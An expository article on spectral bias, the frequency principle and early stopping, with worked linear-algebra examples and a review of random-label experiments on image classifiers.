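# Why neural networks fit informative patterns before noise: anisotropic information retrieval, spectral bias and the frequency principle

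## What it means for a network to fit signal before noise

Training examples nearly always mix a pattern that holds for new cases with accidents that do not, such as wrong labels, odd photographs and coincidences of the sample. A large enough network can fit both, but rarely at the same time. Many networks fit the broad pattern early in training and the accidents late, so a network halfway through training can predict better than the same network at the end. Researchers have studied this ordering since the late 2010s under several names. "Spectral bias" and "frequency principle" refer to one form of it, in which a network fits slow variation before fast variation. "Anisotropic information retrieval" is a broader name for fitting different kinds of information at different speeds.

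### Training, test error and early stopping

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses telling cats from dogs as a running example. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel. The network is a function f(x; θ) that takes such a list x and returns a number, ideally 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Its parameters θ are the adjustable numbers inside it. A training set consists of n photographs x₁, …, xₙ and labels y₁, …, yₙ that somebody has supplied.

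Training needs a loss, a single number for how badly the network does on the training set. A common choice is the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent usually starts from random parameters θ. It finds the direction in which the loss falls most steeply and takes a small step that way, replacing θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. It then repeats this process, often many thousands of times.

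The training error is the average error on the training set. The test error is the average error on examples not used in training, and it is the one that matters in use. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, treat a large difference between the two as the sign of overfitting. For example, Hanada fits a polynomial of degree five to six points scattered around the curve y = x². With six coefficients, the polynomial passes through all six points, but it swings wildly outside the range of the data.

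Like that polynomial, an overparameterised network has enough parameters to fit any labelling of its training set, including a random one. (Some authors use "overparameterised" more loosely, for any model with more parameters than training examples.) Fitting every training label exactly, including any wrong ones, is called interpolation. Duarte and colleagues point out that large networks can interpolate and still score well on test data, although the polynomial suggests that interpolation ruins predictions. Many parameter settings give zero training loss, so the loss alone cannot determine which one a network reaches. The course of training helps determine this, which is one reason to look at what a network fits first.

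Label noise means training labels that are wrong or unrelated to the input. Experimenters often add symmetric noise on purpose by giving each example, with some probability such as 0.4, a label drawn at random. Human annotators tend to make structured errors, such as mistaking huskies for wolves. Training data can also contain accidental patterns even when every label is correct. Hanada imagines a training set with a few white dogs and no white cats. The rule "white means dog" then lowers the training error a little but misclassifies white cats.

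Early stopping means ending training before the training error reaches its minimum. Practitioners usually set aside part of the training data as a validation set, track the error on it, stop when that error begins to rise, and keep the parameters that gave the lowest validation error. They can't use the test set for this, because the stopping time would then be fitted to it. According to Hanada, early stopping works because features common to most cats and most dogs cut the loss drastically, so the network tends to learn them first. It learns the rule about white dogs later, because that rule improves the answer for only a handful of photographs.

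This informal explanation covers most of the subject, including its main weakness. In it, how quickly a network learns a pattern depends on how much the pattern lowers the training loss, regardless of whether the pattern is true. If most of the dogs in the training set were white, the network would also learn early on a false rule linking white fur to dogs.

### Labels as a sum of components

To say that a network fits one part of its labels before another, we need a way to split the labels into parts. In a simple example, eight photographs are in a row with similar ones next to each other, four cats followed by four dogs. An annotator labels cats +1 and dogs −1, but labels the third cat −1 by mistake.

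Any list of eight numbers can be written as a weighted sum of eight fixed patterns. A convenient set is eight rows of +1s and −1s that change sign zero times, once, twice and so on up to seven times. These patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, so each weight can be calculated separately. The correct labels are exactly the pattern with one change of sign, so that pattern has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0. The labels with the mistake agree with that pattern at seven photographs and disagree at one, so its weight drops to (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. Each of the other seven patterns now has a weight of 0.25 or −0.25, which means the mistake has changed all eight weights by the same small amount.

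| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Label in the training set | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Output after fitting the one-change pattern | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Output after fitting all eight patterns | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

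Suppose training fits the one-change pattern before the rest. The network then classifies the third photograph as a cat, contrary to its training label. Each further pattern lowers the output for that photograph by 0.25, so the output reaches zero after three more patterns and −1 after all seven. By then the training error is zero and the network has learned the incorrect label. The example is contrived, because the true labels coincide with one of the patterns and that pattern is fitted first.

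For a real network, the patterns are the eigenvectors of an n × n matrix, where n is the number of training examples. Each entry records how far a training step on one example moves the output on another. An eigenvector is a pattern that the matrix stretches or shrinks without changing its shape. The matrix has n orthogonal eigenvectors, which can be combined to build any vector of labels. The training error splits into one piece per eigenvector, called a mode, and in the simplest case each mode shrinks by its own constant factor at every step.

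When the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line, sine waves are the natural patterns. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network learning y = sin(x) + sin(2x). Early in training, its output is close to sin(x) alone, and the faster wave appears later. A plot of the total loss would not show this order, because it adds together the errors at all frequencies. Similarly, *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which the loss curve was smooth even though particular skills improved abruptly. Those gains were visible only after splitting the loss by type of example.

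### Response frequency and image frequency

When the inputs are images, "frequency" can mean two different things. Image frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to its neighbours. A blank grey image has only the zero frequency, and a sharp edge adds high ones. Response frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. Xu and colleagues explain it with the handwritten zeros and ones of MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 784 pixels each. A classifier for these images is a function from 784 numbers to one, and its frequency along the i-th coordinate measures how fast the answer changes as the brightness of the i-th pixel changes. If the function has a large high-frequency component, a tiny change to one pixel can change the answer.

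A network's response frequency can be low when the image contains high-frequency detail, and vice versa. A network that reports the average brightness of a photograph has a low response frequency, even when the photograph shows gravel and is full of fine detail. A network that rounds the average brightness to a whole number and reports whether the result is odd or even has a high response frequency, even on a photograph of a clear sky, because its answer flips back and forth as the picture brightens.

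Spectral bias and the frequency principle concern response frequency. In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) write that response frequency is widely confused with image frequency. According to them, networks learn low response frequencies before high ones, but the order for image frequencies depends on which ones dominate the dataset. Natural photographs have most of their strength at low image frequencies, so networks often learn those first too, which probably contributes to the confusion.

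Response frequency is also hard to measure, because a full Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves, would need dense samples along each of thousands of input directions. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) used substitutes in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. In one, they blended one photograph into another over some 50 to 100 small steps and recorded how smoothly the output changed. In another, they added a wave of known frequency to the training labels and checked whether the network learned it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately and never learned the highest-frequency ones in 250 passes through the data. The networks most readily learned label patterns that depended on low image frequencies, which connects the two kinds of frequency.

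### Three claims that can fail separately

The phrase "anisotropic information retrieval" comes from *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). "Anisotropic" means different in different directions, here the eigenvectors. "Retrieval" means recovery during training, not searching documents. The idea is modeled on a family of image-restoration methods that recover the features of the picture in early iterations and let the noise back in later.

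The idea is attractive partly because it runs several claims together:

1. Gradient descent fits different components of the labels at different speeds.
2. The components it fits quickly are the informative ones, meaning those that help on new examples.
3. Limiting the training time therefore acts as regularisation: it gives up some accuracy on the training set in return for a lower test error.

A gap in speed is the easiest of these to check and the least informative on its own. Its size depends on the matrix that links the examples. If that matrix stretched every pattern equally, the error would shrink at the same rate in all of them, and no pattern would be fitted first. Not all iterative methods favour low frequencies. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) contrasts neural networks with the conventional iterative schemes of numerical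 linear algebra, which reduce high-frequency error first. Xu and colleagues found this order when they solved a differential equation with the Jacobi method, which improves an approximate solution by repeated correction.

Whether the components a network learns fastest are useful depends on the task. The parity function, which multiplies together a string of +1s and −1s, consists entirely of high response frequencies because changing any single entry flips the result. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible strings of length ten. A sample this sparse contains low-frequency waves that the full function lacks, an effect called aliasing. On their account, the network fits low frequencies first, as usual, but here these are artefacts of the sample and don't help it predict parity on other strings. Its outputs on the full set of strings were indeed wrong at almost every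 frequency.

A network can also neglect one useful pattern because it learns another faster. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each input combined a simple digit with a more complex photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph.

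Dong and colleagues identify informative content with the few eigenvectors that have the largest eigenvalues, which are the ones gradient descent fits fastest. The content fitted fastest is therefore informative by definition. Testing the claim that networks fit informative content first requires a separate standard, such as agreement with the correct labels or error on new data.

Even when the fast components are informative, early stopping helps only if the slow components hold mostly noise, fitting that noise noticeably increases error on new data, and someone can find the right time to stop. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that early stopping can help a simple linear classifier with more parameters than examples, whose error on new data is small at a well-chosen stopping time and grows as training approaches interpolation.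 The guarantee assumes an ideal stopping time, but in practice the stopping time has to be estimated from a validation set. Fitting noise can also do little harm. Duarte and colleagues describe "benign overfitting", in which a model reaches zero training loss and its error on new data stays small. If the labels contain no noise, the slow components are part of the signal, and stopping early leaves them unlearned.

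## Early stopping in linear problems, before deep learning

By the 1970s applied mathematicians were studying early stopping for problems such as recovering a sharp image from a blurred one. In 1989 Nelson Morgan and Hervé Bourlard reported that it helped neural networks. In linear problems, a few lines of algebra describe the whole course of training, so we can calculate when stopping early lowers the error and when it raises it.

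### Gradient descent one mode at a time

A linear model predicts each label as a weighted sum of the example's features. If the rows of a matrix X hold the features of the n training examples and w is the list of weights, the predictions are Xw. Take the loss to be half the average squared error, because the half cancels a factor of 2 later:

L(w) = (1/2n) ‖y − Xw‖²

A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w with w + (η/n)Xᵀ(y − Xw). Multiplying by X shows what the step does to the predictions u = Xw:

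u ← u + ηK(y − u), where K = XXᵀ/n

For a linear model, K is the matrix that links the examples. Subtracting both sides from y gives the rule for the training error r = y − u:

r ← (I − ηK)r

Now split r along the eigenvectors of K. K multiplies the component along the i-th eigenvector by its eigenvalue λᵢ and doesn't mix it with the others, so each step multiplies the error in mode i by 1 − ηλᵢ. If the weights start at zero, the error at the start is simply y. After t steps a fraction (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of it remains in mode i, and the fitted fraction is

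fᵢ(t) = 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ

This is the spectral filter of gradient descent. When ηλᵢ is small, half of the mode is in place after about 0.69/(ηλᵢ) steps, so a mode with a tenth of the eigenvalue takes ten times as long. (The same equation governs very wide networks, with a different K.)

The filter depends only on the inputs, the learning rate and the number of steps, not on the labels, so gradient descent fits the signal and the noise within a mode at the same speed. Early stopping can separate signal from noise only to the extent that they lie in different modes.

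### The same stopping time can help or hurt

Suppose three modes have ηλ equal to 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005. The true signal has components 3, 1 and 0, and noise adds 0.5 to each, so the labels have components 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5. The table shows the squared error against the true signal, summed over the modes. Its last column repeats the calculation with the order of the signal's components reversed, to 0, 1 and 3.

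| Step | Fast mode fitted | Middle mode fitted | Slow mode fitted | Error, signal (3, 1, 0) | Error, signal (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2.42 | 9.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 8.41 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 7.36 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 3.12 |
| 1000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

When the signal is in the fast modes, stopping at step 20 is close to ideal. The fast mode has already fit its noise, which adds 0.25 to the error, but the middle mode is at 0.96, close to its true value of 1, and the slow mode has fit little noise. Further training triples the error, even though the squared error on the training labels falls from 0.49 at step 20 to almost zero at step 1000.

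With the signal reversed, stopping at step 20, as in the first problem, leaves about 90% of the slow mode missing and gives ten times the error of training to the end. The error is lowest around step 388, at 0.50.

These figures slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the noise here always has the same sign as the signal, so an output can pass through the right value on its way to the wrong one. If the noise in each mode were equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, the error at step 20 in the first problem would average 0.48, still well below 0.75. In the reversed problem, stopping early would barely help. The lowest average error would be 0.74, near step 720, compared with 0.75 at the end.

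In general, if mode i has signal sᵢ and noise with mean zero and variance σ², its expected squared error is

(1 − fᵢ)² sᵢ² + fᵢ² σ²

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from signal that training has not yet fitted, and the second is the variance, which comes from noise that it has fitted. Their sum is smallest when fᵢ = sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + σ²). For signals of 3, 1 and 0, the ideal fractions are about 0.97, 0.8 and 0. Early stopping adjusts only the number of steps, and after any number of steps the fast modes are fitted more completely than the slow ones. It can come close to the ideal fractions if they decrease as the eigenvalues decrease, but in the reversed problem they increase.

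### Landweber iteration and image restoration

The early work concerned a harder version of this problem. Suppose a camera turns a sharp image x into a blurred, noisy one, y = Ax + noise, where the matrix A describes the blur. Landweber iteration starts from a blank image and repeats

x ← x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax)

This is gradient descent on the squared difference between the blurred estimate and the data. The worked example only needed good predictions, but here the aim is to recover x itself, which makes noise more harmful. If the blur reduces a pattern of fine stripes to a hundredth of its strength, undoing the blur multiplies that component of the data by 100, including any noise in it.

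Fortunately, the iteration does this slowly. With η = 1, the first step recovers only about one ten-thousandth of the stripes, because their eigenvalue is the square of 1/100. The estimate first approaches the true image, then moves away from it as the amplified noise builds up. Mathematicians call this semi-convergence.

The same amplification occurs in regression when the goal is to estimate the weights. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive the error mode by mode. A fully fitted mode contributes noise of σ²/(nλᵢ), which is very large when λᵢ is small.

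Inverse scale space methods, which Dong and colleagues cite as a precedent, apply a similar idea to removing noise from images. An ordinary scale space starts from a noisy picture and gradually smooths it, so that fine detail disappears first. An inverse scale space starts from a blank or uniform picture and moves towards the noisy one, and the user stops it partway. The simplest version, which penalises squared differences in brightness, restores a wave of frequency k at a rate proportional to 1/k². Its filter, 1 − exp(−t/k²), has the same form as the filter for gradient descent with very small steps, with 1/k² as the eigenvalue.

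Later versions penalise the total variation of the picture, which is the sum of the absolute differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The Fourier modes then no longer evolve separately, and the features that return early are not simply the low image frequencies. A bright disc on a dark background returns whole, with its sharp edge, and large or bright discs return before small or faint ones.

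### Choosing when to stop

The algebra above also applies to curved functions if K comes from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input is then a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs.

*On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) compares two runs of gradient descent that start from the same point. One uses a sample of m training examples. The other is a theoretical run that uses the true distribution of the data and converges to the true function. The two runs are close early in training, but the run on the sample usually ends at a function that fits the sample and predicts poorly on new data.

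With a constant learning rate, their bound on the gap between the runs after t steps on m examples grows like t/√m. Their bound on the ideal run's distance from the truth shrinks like 1/tʳ, where r is larger when the true function is more concentrated in components with large eigenvalues. The two bounds balance at about t = m^(1/(2r+2)), which is ten steps for r = 1 and 10,000 examples.

This result is more a guarantee than a practical method, because r is unknown for real problems. It also assumes that the signal is concentrated in the fast components, which the label experiments on neural networks had to test.

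Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, found a stopping rule that can be computed from the training data. They began with a simulation that used 100 evenly spaced points, a V-shaped true function and noise of variance 1. With each of two kernels, the error against the true function reached its minimum by about step 20 and then rose.

Let τ be the sum of the learning rates used so far. Rearranged, their rule is to stop just before

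(σ²/n) Σᵢ min(1, τλᵢ) exceeds 1/(4e²τ)

where e ≈ 2.718. The quantity min(1, τλᵢ) is a rough stand-in for the fitted fraction of mode i, never less than that fraction and at most twice as large. The left side therefore estimates how much noise the model has absorbed. The right side falls as training continues, in step with their bound on the signal still missing. Using the rule requires the eigenvalues of K, which come from the inputs, and an estimate of the noise variance σ².

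Raskutti and colleagues proved that, for several standard kernels, including those for functions with a given number of derivatives, no method can beat this rule by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They also compared it with holding out half the data and with a standard statistical estimate of the error, running 10,000 trials at each sample size. Their rule had the lowest error of the three with more than 50 examples. But it assumes that the true function suits the chosen kernel, and they caution that holding out data might be more robust if it doesn't.

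Another option, called the discrepancy principle, is to stop when the training error falls to the level expected from noise alone. In the three-mode example, the noise has a total squared size of 0.75. The training error first drops below that at step 15 for the signal (3, 1, 0) and at step 279 for the reversed signal. Stopping there gives errors of 0.29 and 0.63 in the recovered signals, both lower than at step 1000. The rule requires only the size of the noise. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) develops a rule of this type that needs no validation set. In simulations it performed about as well as cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out different parts of the data.

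### Early stopping against ridge regression

Ridge regression limits overfitting with a penalty instead of a stopping time. It minimises the average squared error plus c‖w‖², where a larger c forces smaller weights. The solution fits a fraction

λᵢ/(λᵢ + c)

of mode i. Like early stopping, it fits modes with large eigenvalues almost completely and suppresses those with small ones. The natural match is c = 1/τ, where τ is the learning rate times the number of steps. At step 20 of the example, gradient descent has fitted 1.00, 0.64 and 0.095 of the three modes. The matching ridge penalty gives 0.91, 0.50 and 0.091.

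Ali and colleagues studied how much this difference matters. They considered the limit of infinitely small steps, where the gradient descent filter becomes 1 − exp(−τλᵢ), and showed that no choice of c makes this equal to the ridge filter at every eigenvalue. But they proved that, with c = 1/τ, gradient descent's expected error in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. The result holds for any features, true weights and stopping time, provided that the noise is uncorrelated between examples and has the same variance in each.

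The proof compares gradient descent with ridge in each mode, with x = τλᵢ. Ridge leaves a fraction 1/(1 + x) of the mode unfitted, and gradient descent leaves e⁻ˣ, which is never larger, so its bias is no worse. Ridge fits a fraction x/(1 + x), and gradient descent fits at most 1.2985 times as much, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. Summing over the modes shows that the total risk is also at most 1.69 times that of ridge.

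When each method uses its best setting and the error is averaged over true weights with no preferred direction, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. It was 1.0036 in a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features. For prediction on new inputs, Ali and colleagues proved the 1.69 bound only for error averaged this way, and did not know whether it holds for every fixed set of true weights.

Ridge can also do worse than early stopping when the true function lies very heavily in the fast components, an effect that Yao and colleagues discuss as saturation. In the example, ridge still leaves 9% of the fast mode unfitted at step 20, while gradient descent leaves about a millionth. To fit the fast mode equally well, ridge would need a penalty so small that it would also fit nearly all the noise in the slow modes.

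Early-stopped gradient descent corresponds exactly to a penalty that differs between modes. Ali and colleagues show that the penalty on mode i is λᵢ/(exp(τλᵢ) − 1), which is close to 1/τ for slow modes and almost zero for fast ones. Dong and colleagues therefore overstated the match when they called early stopping of gradient descent "equivalent" to ridge regression. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) also cite results from 2025 and 2026 in which the best stopping time and the best ridge penalty lead to different errors.

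The amount of computation can matter more than these differences. With n examples, kernel ridge regression takes on the order of n³ operations for each penalty tried. Gradient descent takes about n² operations per step, and a single run gives the estimates for all the candidate stopping times.

### Why the Jacobi method removes high frequencies first

So far the fast modes have mostly been the smooth ones. Nothing in the algebra requires this, and the Jacobi method reverses it.

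Poisson's equation in one dimension, −u″ = g, asks for a curve u with a given curvature. To solve it numerically, divide the interval into n equal pieces of width h and replace the second derivative with differences between neighbouring points. The Jacobi method then repeatedly updates every point from its two neighbours:

uⱼ ← (uⱼ₋₁ + uⱼ₊₁ + h²gⱼ)/2

The true solution of these difference equations satisfies this exactly, so subtracting it removes g and leaves the new error at each point equal to the average of the old errors on either side. Averaging quickly flattens an error that wiggles every few points, but it barely changes one that forms a single broad hump, because the error at each point is already close to the errors at its neighbours.

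Xu and colleagues calculate that an error shaped like a sine wave with k half-waves across the interval shrinks by a factor of cos(kπ/n) at each step. With n = 100, an error with 25 half-waves halves every two steps, while the broadest error, with k = 1, takes about 1,400.

The largest values of k are an exception. For k = 99, the factor is about −0.9995, so the most jagged error changes sign at each step and hardly shrinks. The usual remedy is damping, which moves each point only two-thirds of the way to its new value. Every error with k of at least n/2 then shrinks by a factor of at least three per step.

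Multigrid methods build on this. A few damped Jacobi steps remove the jagged part of the error and leave a smooth part, which a grid with half as many points can represent well. Each wave in the smooth part spans fewer points on the coarser grid, so its frequency is higher relative to the grid spacing and Jacobi steps remove it faster. The method repeats this on successively coarser grids, then carries the corrections back to the finest one.

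Jacobi's update has the same form as gradient descent on least squares, u ← u + η(b − Au), with η = 1/2 and b = h²g for Jacobi. Its error factors are therefore 1 − ηλₖ. But here the matrix A takes second differences, which are large for jagged curves and small for smooth ones, so its largest eigenvalues belong to high frequencies.

One of the kernels that Raskutti and colleagues used, min(x, x′), is the inverse of the second-derivative operator, up to a condition at one end of the interval. Inverting an operator turns its largest eigenvalues into the smallest, so gradient descent with this kernel fits the smoothest component fastest, nine times as fast as the next one and 25 times as fast as the one after that. This order comes from the operator, since iteration alone does not determine whether smooth or rough components are fitted first.

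Jacobi and similar iterative solvers for linear equations reduce high-frequency error first, and multigrid is useful because they leave low-frequency error behind. The 2019 paper on anisotropic information retrieval by Dong and colleagues mistakenly says that iterative solvers fit low frequencies first and that multigrid exploits this, citing a 1992 paper by Jinchao Xu. Low frequencies do come first in Landweber iteration on a blurred image, since blurring preserves them best. This mistake doesn't affect the paper's main derivation, which orders components by eigenvalue.

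Xu and colleagues also solved Poisson's equation with a neural network. Its loss was essentially the energy that the Jacobi method lowers, plus a penalty for wrong values at the ends of the interval, yet the network fitted the low frequencies first, the reverse of Jacobi's order. Jacobi adjusts the values on the grid directly, whereas training adjusts parameters that each affect the curve at many points, and this changes which errors shrink fastest. Xu and colleagues then combined the two methods by training the network until it had fitted the low frequencies and using its output as the starting point for Jacobi. Switching too early left low-frequency errors that Jacobi reduces slowly, while switching too late meant spending training time on high frequencies that Jacobi would have fixed quickly.

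## Random-label experiments, 2016–2019

We cannot determine from linear theory whether the signal in real data lies in the components that a network fits quickly. Researchers obtained the first evidence by deliberately corrupting training labels, so that they knew which labels were noise.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers after replacing every training label with a random one. On the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

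The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there. Zhang and colleagues did not retune any training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On CIFAR-10, networks even fitted images made of random pixels.

This was a puzzle because statistical learning theory usually explains good test performance by limited capacity. If a model can fit only a few of the possible labellings, it is unlikely to fit the training labels by luck, so a low training error is evidence of a low test error. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is the best agreement a model can reach with random labels, averaged over those labels:

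R = E[ maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and h ranges over the functions the model can produce, with outputs of +1 or −1. If the model can match every labelling, R equals 1 and the resulting bound on test error is trivial. The network that scored 85.75% could also fit random labels, so limited capacity can't explain why it did well on the true ones.

Explicit regularisation did not explain why the networks generalised either. The 85.75% came from a run without it. Adding random cropping of the training images and a penalty on large weights raised it only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing all such measures cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

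Early stopping had mixed effects. On ImageNet without regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training but ended at 59.80%. Picking the peak on the test set slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, as Zhang and colleagues point out. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, they saw no benefit.

They also found that training slowed as the share of random labels grew. The linear model gives a plausible reason, since random labels spread over all the modes and true labels may lie mostly in the ones learned quickly. But a difference in total training time doesn't show what a network learns first when a dataset contains both kinds of label.

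### Real data against noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks memorise real data the way they must memorise noise. They used fully connected networks (multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) with two layers of 4,096 units on MNIST, and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They compared real data with two kinds of noise: random labels on real images, and random pixels in place of images. They did not formally define memorisation, but used the word for whatever networks did when trained on noise.

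In the first test in "A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" (2017), Arpit et al. trained an MLP for one epoch (a single pass through the data) from 100 different random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, the counts varied no more than they would if every example had the same chance of being right. With real images and random labels, the counts varied more than chance would predict, though much less than with real data, which suggests that the networks found some shared patterns.

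The second test measured how much each training example influenced later training. For an example x, Arpit and colleagues calculated how strongly the average loss after t steps would respond to a small change in x:

gₓ(t) = ‖∂Lₜ/∂x‖₁

They averaged this over training and summarised its spread across examples with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all examples matter equally and approaches 1 when a few dominate. On real digits a few examples had most of the influence, whereas on noise nearly every example mattered. One would expect this if many real examples repeat the same information. The calculation requires differentiating through the training steps, and the published curves come from a tiny network with two layers of 16 units, trained on 1,000 shrunken digits.

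The third test measured the number of epochs needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding examples always lengthened training, but much more so when the data contained noise, in this case images of random pixels. Adding units shortened training, though the benefit levelled off sooner on real data. Redundancy is again the natural explanation. A network that has learned to recognise sevens needs little extra training for another seven, but a new noise image has nothing in common with the old ones.

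None of these three tests follows the order of learning within a single run. For that, Arpit and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, a measure of how complicated a network's decisions are around real data. An image x is critical if some image x̂ within a small distance r of it gets a different predicted class:

‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r, with class(x̂) ≠ class(x)

The norm is the largest change to any one pixel. They set r to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small to see, and searched for such changes around each validation image. The ratio is the fraction of images for which the search succeeds. The ratio rose during training on real data and on both kinds of noise, and was higher on noise.

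The most direct evidence came from datasets with between 20% and 80% of the labels replaced by random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then fell as the network fitted the remaining labels. The critical sample ratio rose sharply over the same period. Since the validation labels were correct, the early peak shows that the network had learned something true before it fitted most of the noise. The peak doesn't show which training labels the network had fitted by then, because the training curve combines the correct and the random ones.

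Arpit and colleagues also tested whether regularisation slows memorisation more than it slows useful learning. The most effective method was dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step. With suitable settings, it greatly reduced how well a network fitted random labels and barely changed the best validation accuracy on real data. They agreed with Zhang and colleagues' finding that good test performance doesn't require regularisation, but argued that no measure of capacity that ignores the dataset could explain that performance, because the same network behaves differently on different data.

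### Learning from mostly wrong labels

When Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones, they both added noise and reduced the number of correct labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) separated these effects by keeping every correctly labelled image and adding randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, they added 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. About 11 of every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance, yet a small convolutional network scored 91% on a clean test set. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for each correct one, a 101-layer network scored 85%.

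Rolnick and colleagues suggest that networks tolerate random labels because of averaging. Gradient descent on a large dataset usually computes each step from a batch of examples. Random labels push the network in conflicting directions and roughly cancel, while correct labels push it the same way. As this account predicts, larger batches made a network more robust. When the researchers imitated an infinitely large batch by averaging the loss over the noise, accuracy did not fall as noise increased.

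Networks need more correct labels as the noise increases. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Structured noise, in which some wrong classes were more common than others, did little extra damage until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved a limiting version of this in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). If a classifier's estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones as data grow, its predictions under symmetric noise become as good as possible, provided that fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of classes. Below that limit, the right label is still the most common one. For ten classes the limit is 90%, just above the 89% in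 the hardest MNIST experiment.

These results are sometimes taken as support for the idea that networks learn signal first, but they don't test it. Rolnick and colleagues measured accuracy after training, not during it. In their main experiments, the same image also appeared many times with different labels, so no network could have fitted them all. A majority vote over the labels of each image would recover the right answer without any difference in learning speed. (Their results on MNIST were nearly the same when each random label came with a new image.)

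### How much a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared the early network with a specific simple model, a linear classifier. Equal accuracy would not show that the two had learned the same thing, since they could be right about different images. The comparison therefore uses mutual information. Let I(F; Y) be the number of bits that the network's prediction F reveals about the true label Y, and let I(F; Y | L) be what it still reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction L. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

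μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

They measured this on test data when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with a classifier that was right as often as the linear one, but on randomly chosen examples.

| Task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Share of network's performance it explains | Share explained by random classifier of equal accuracy |
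|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Artificial data, a line plus a sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

A linear classifier explains about three-quarters to four-fifths of the early performance, somewhat less than the "almost all" claimed in the paper's abstract. The random classifier explains much less, though the gap is modest on MNIST. The result in the third row is the least independent, although it looks the most striking. Many linear classifiers did about equally well on that task, so Nakkiran and colleagues chose one by training it to imitate the network.

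As the network went on to fit the whole training set, the amount explained by the linear classifier levelled off and did not shrink. This suggests one way a network can fit noise and still predict well. The early network agrees with a linear classifier on typical data, but it is not itself linear and can behave quite differently on other inputs.

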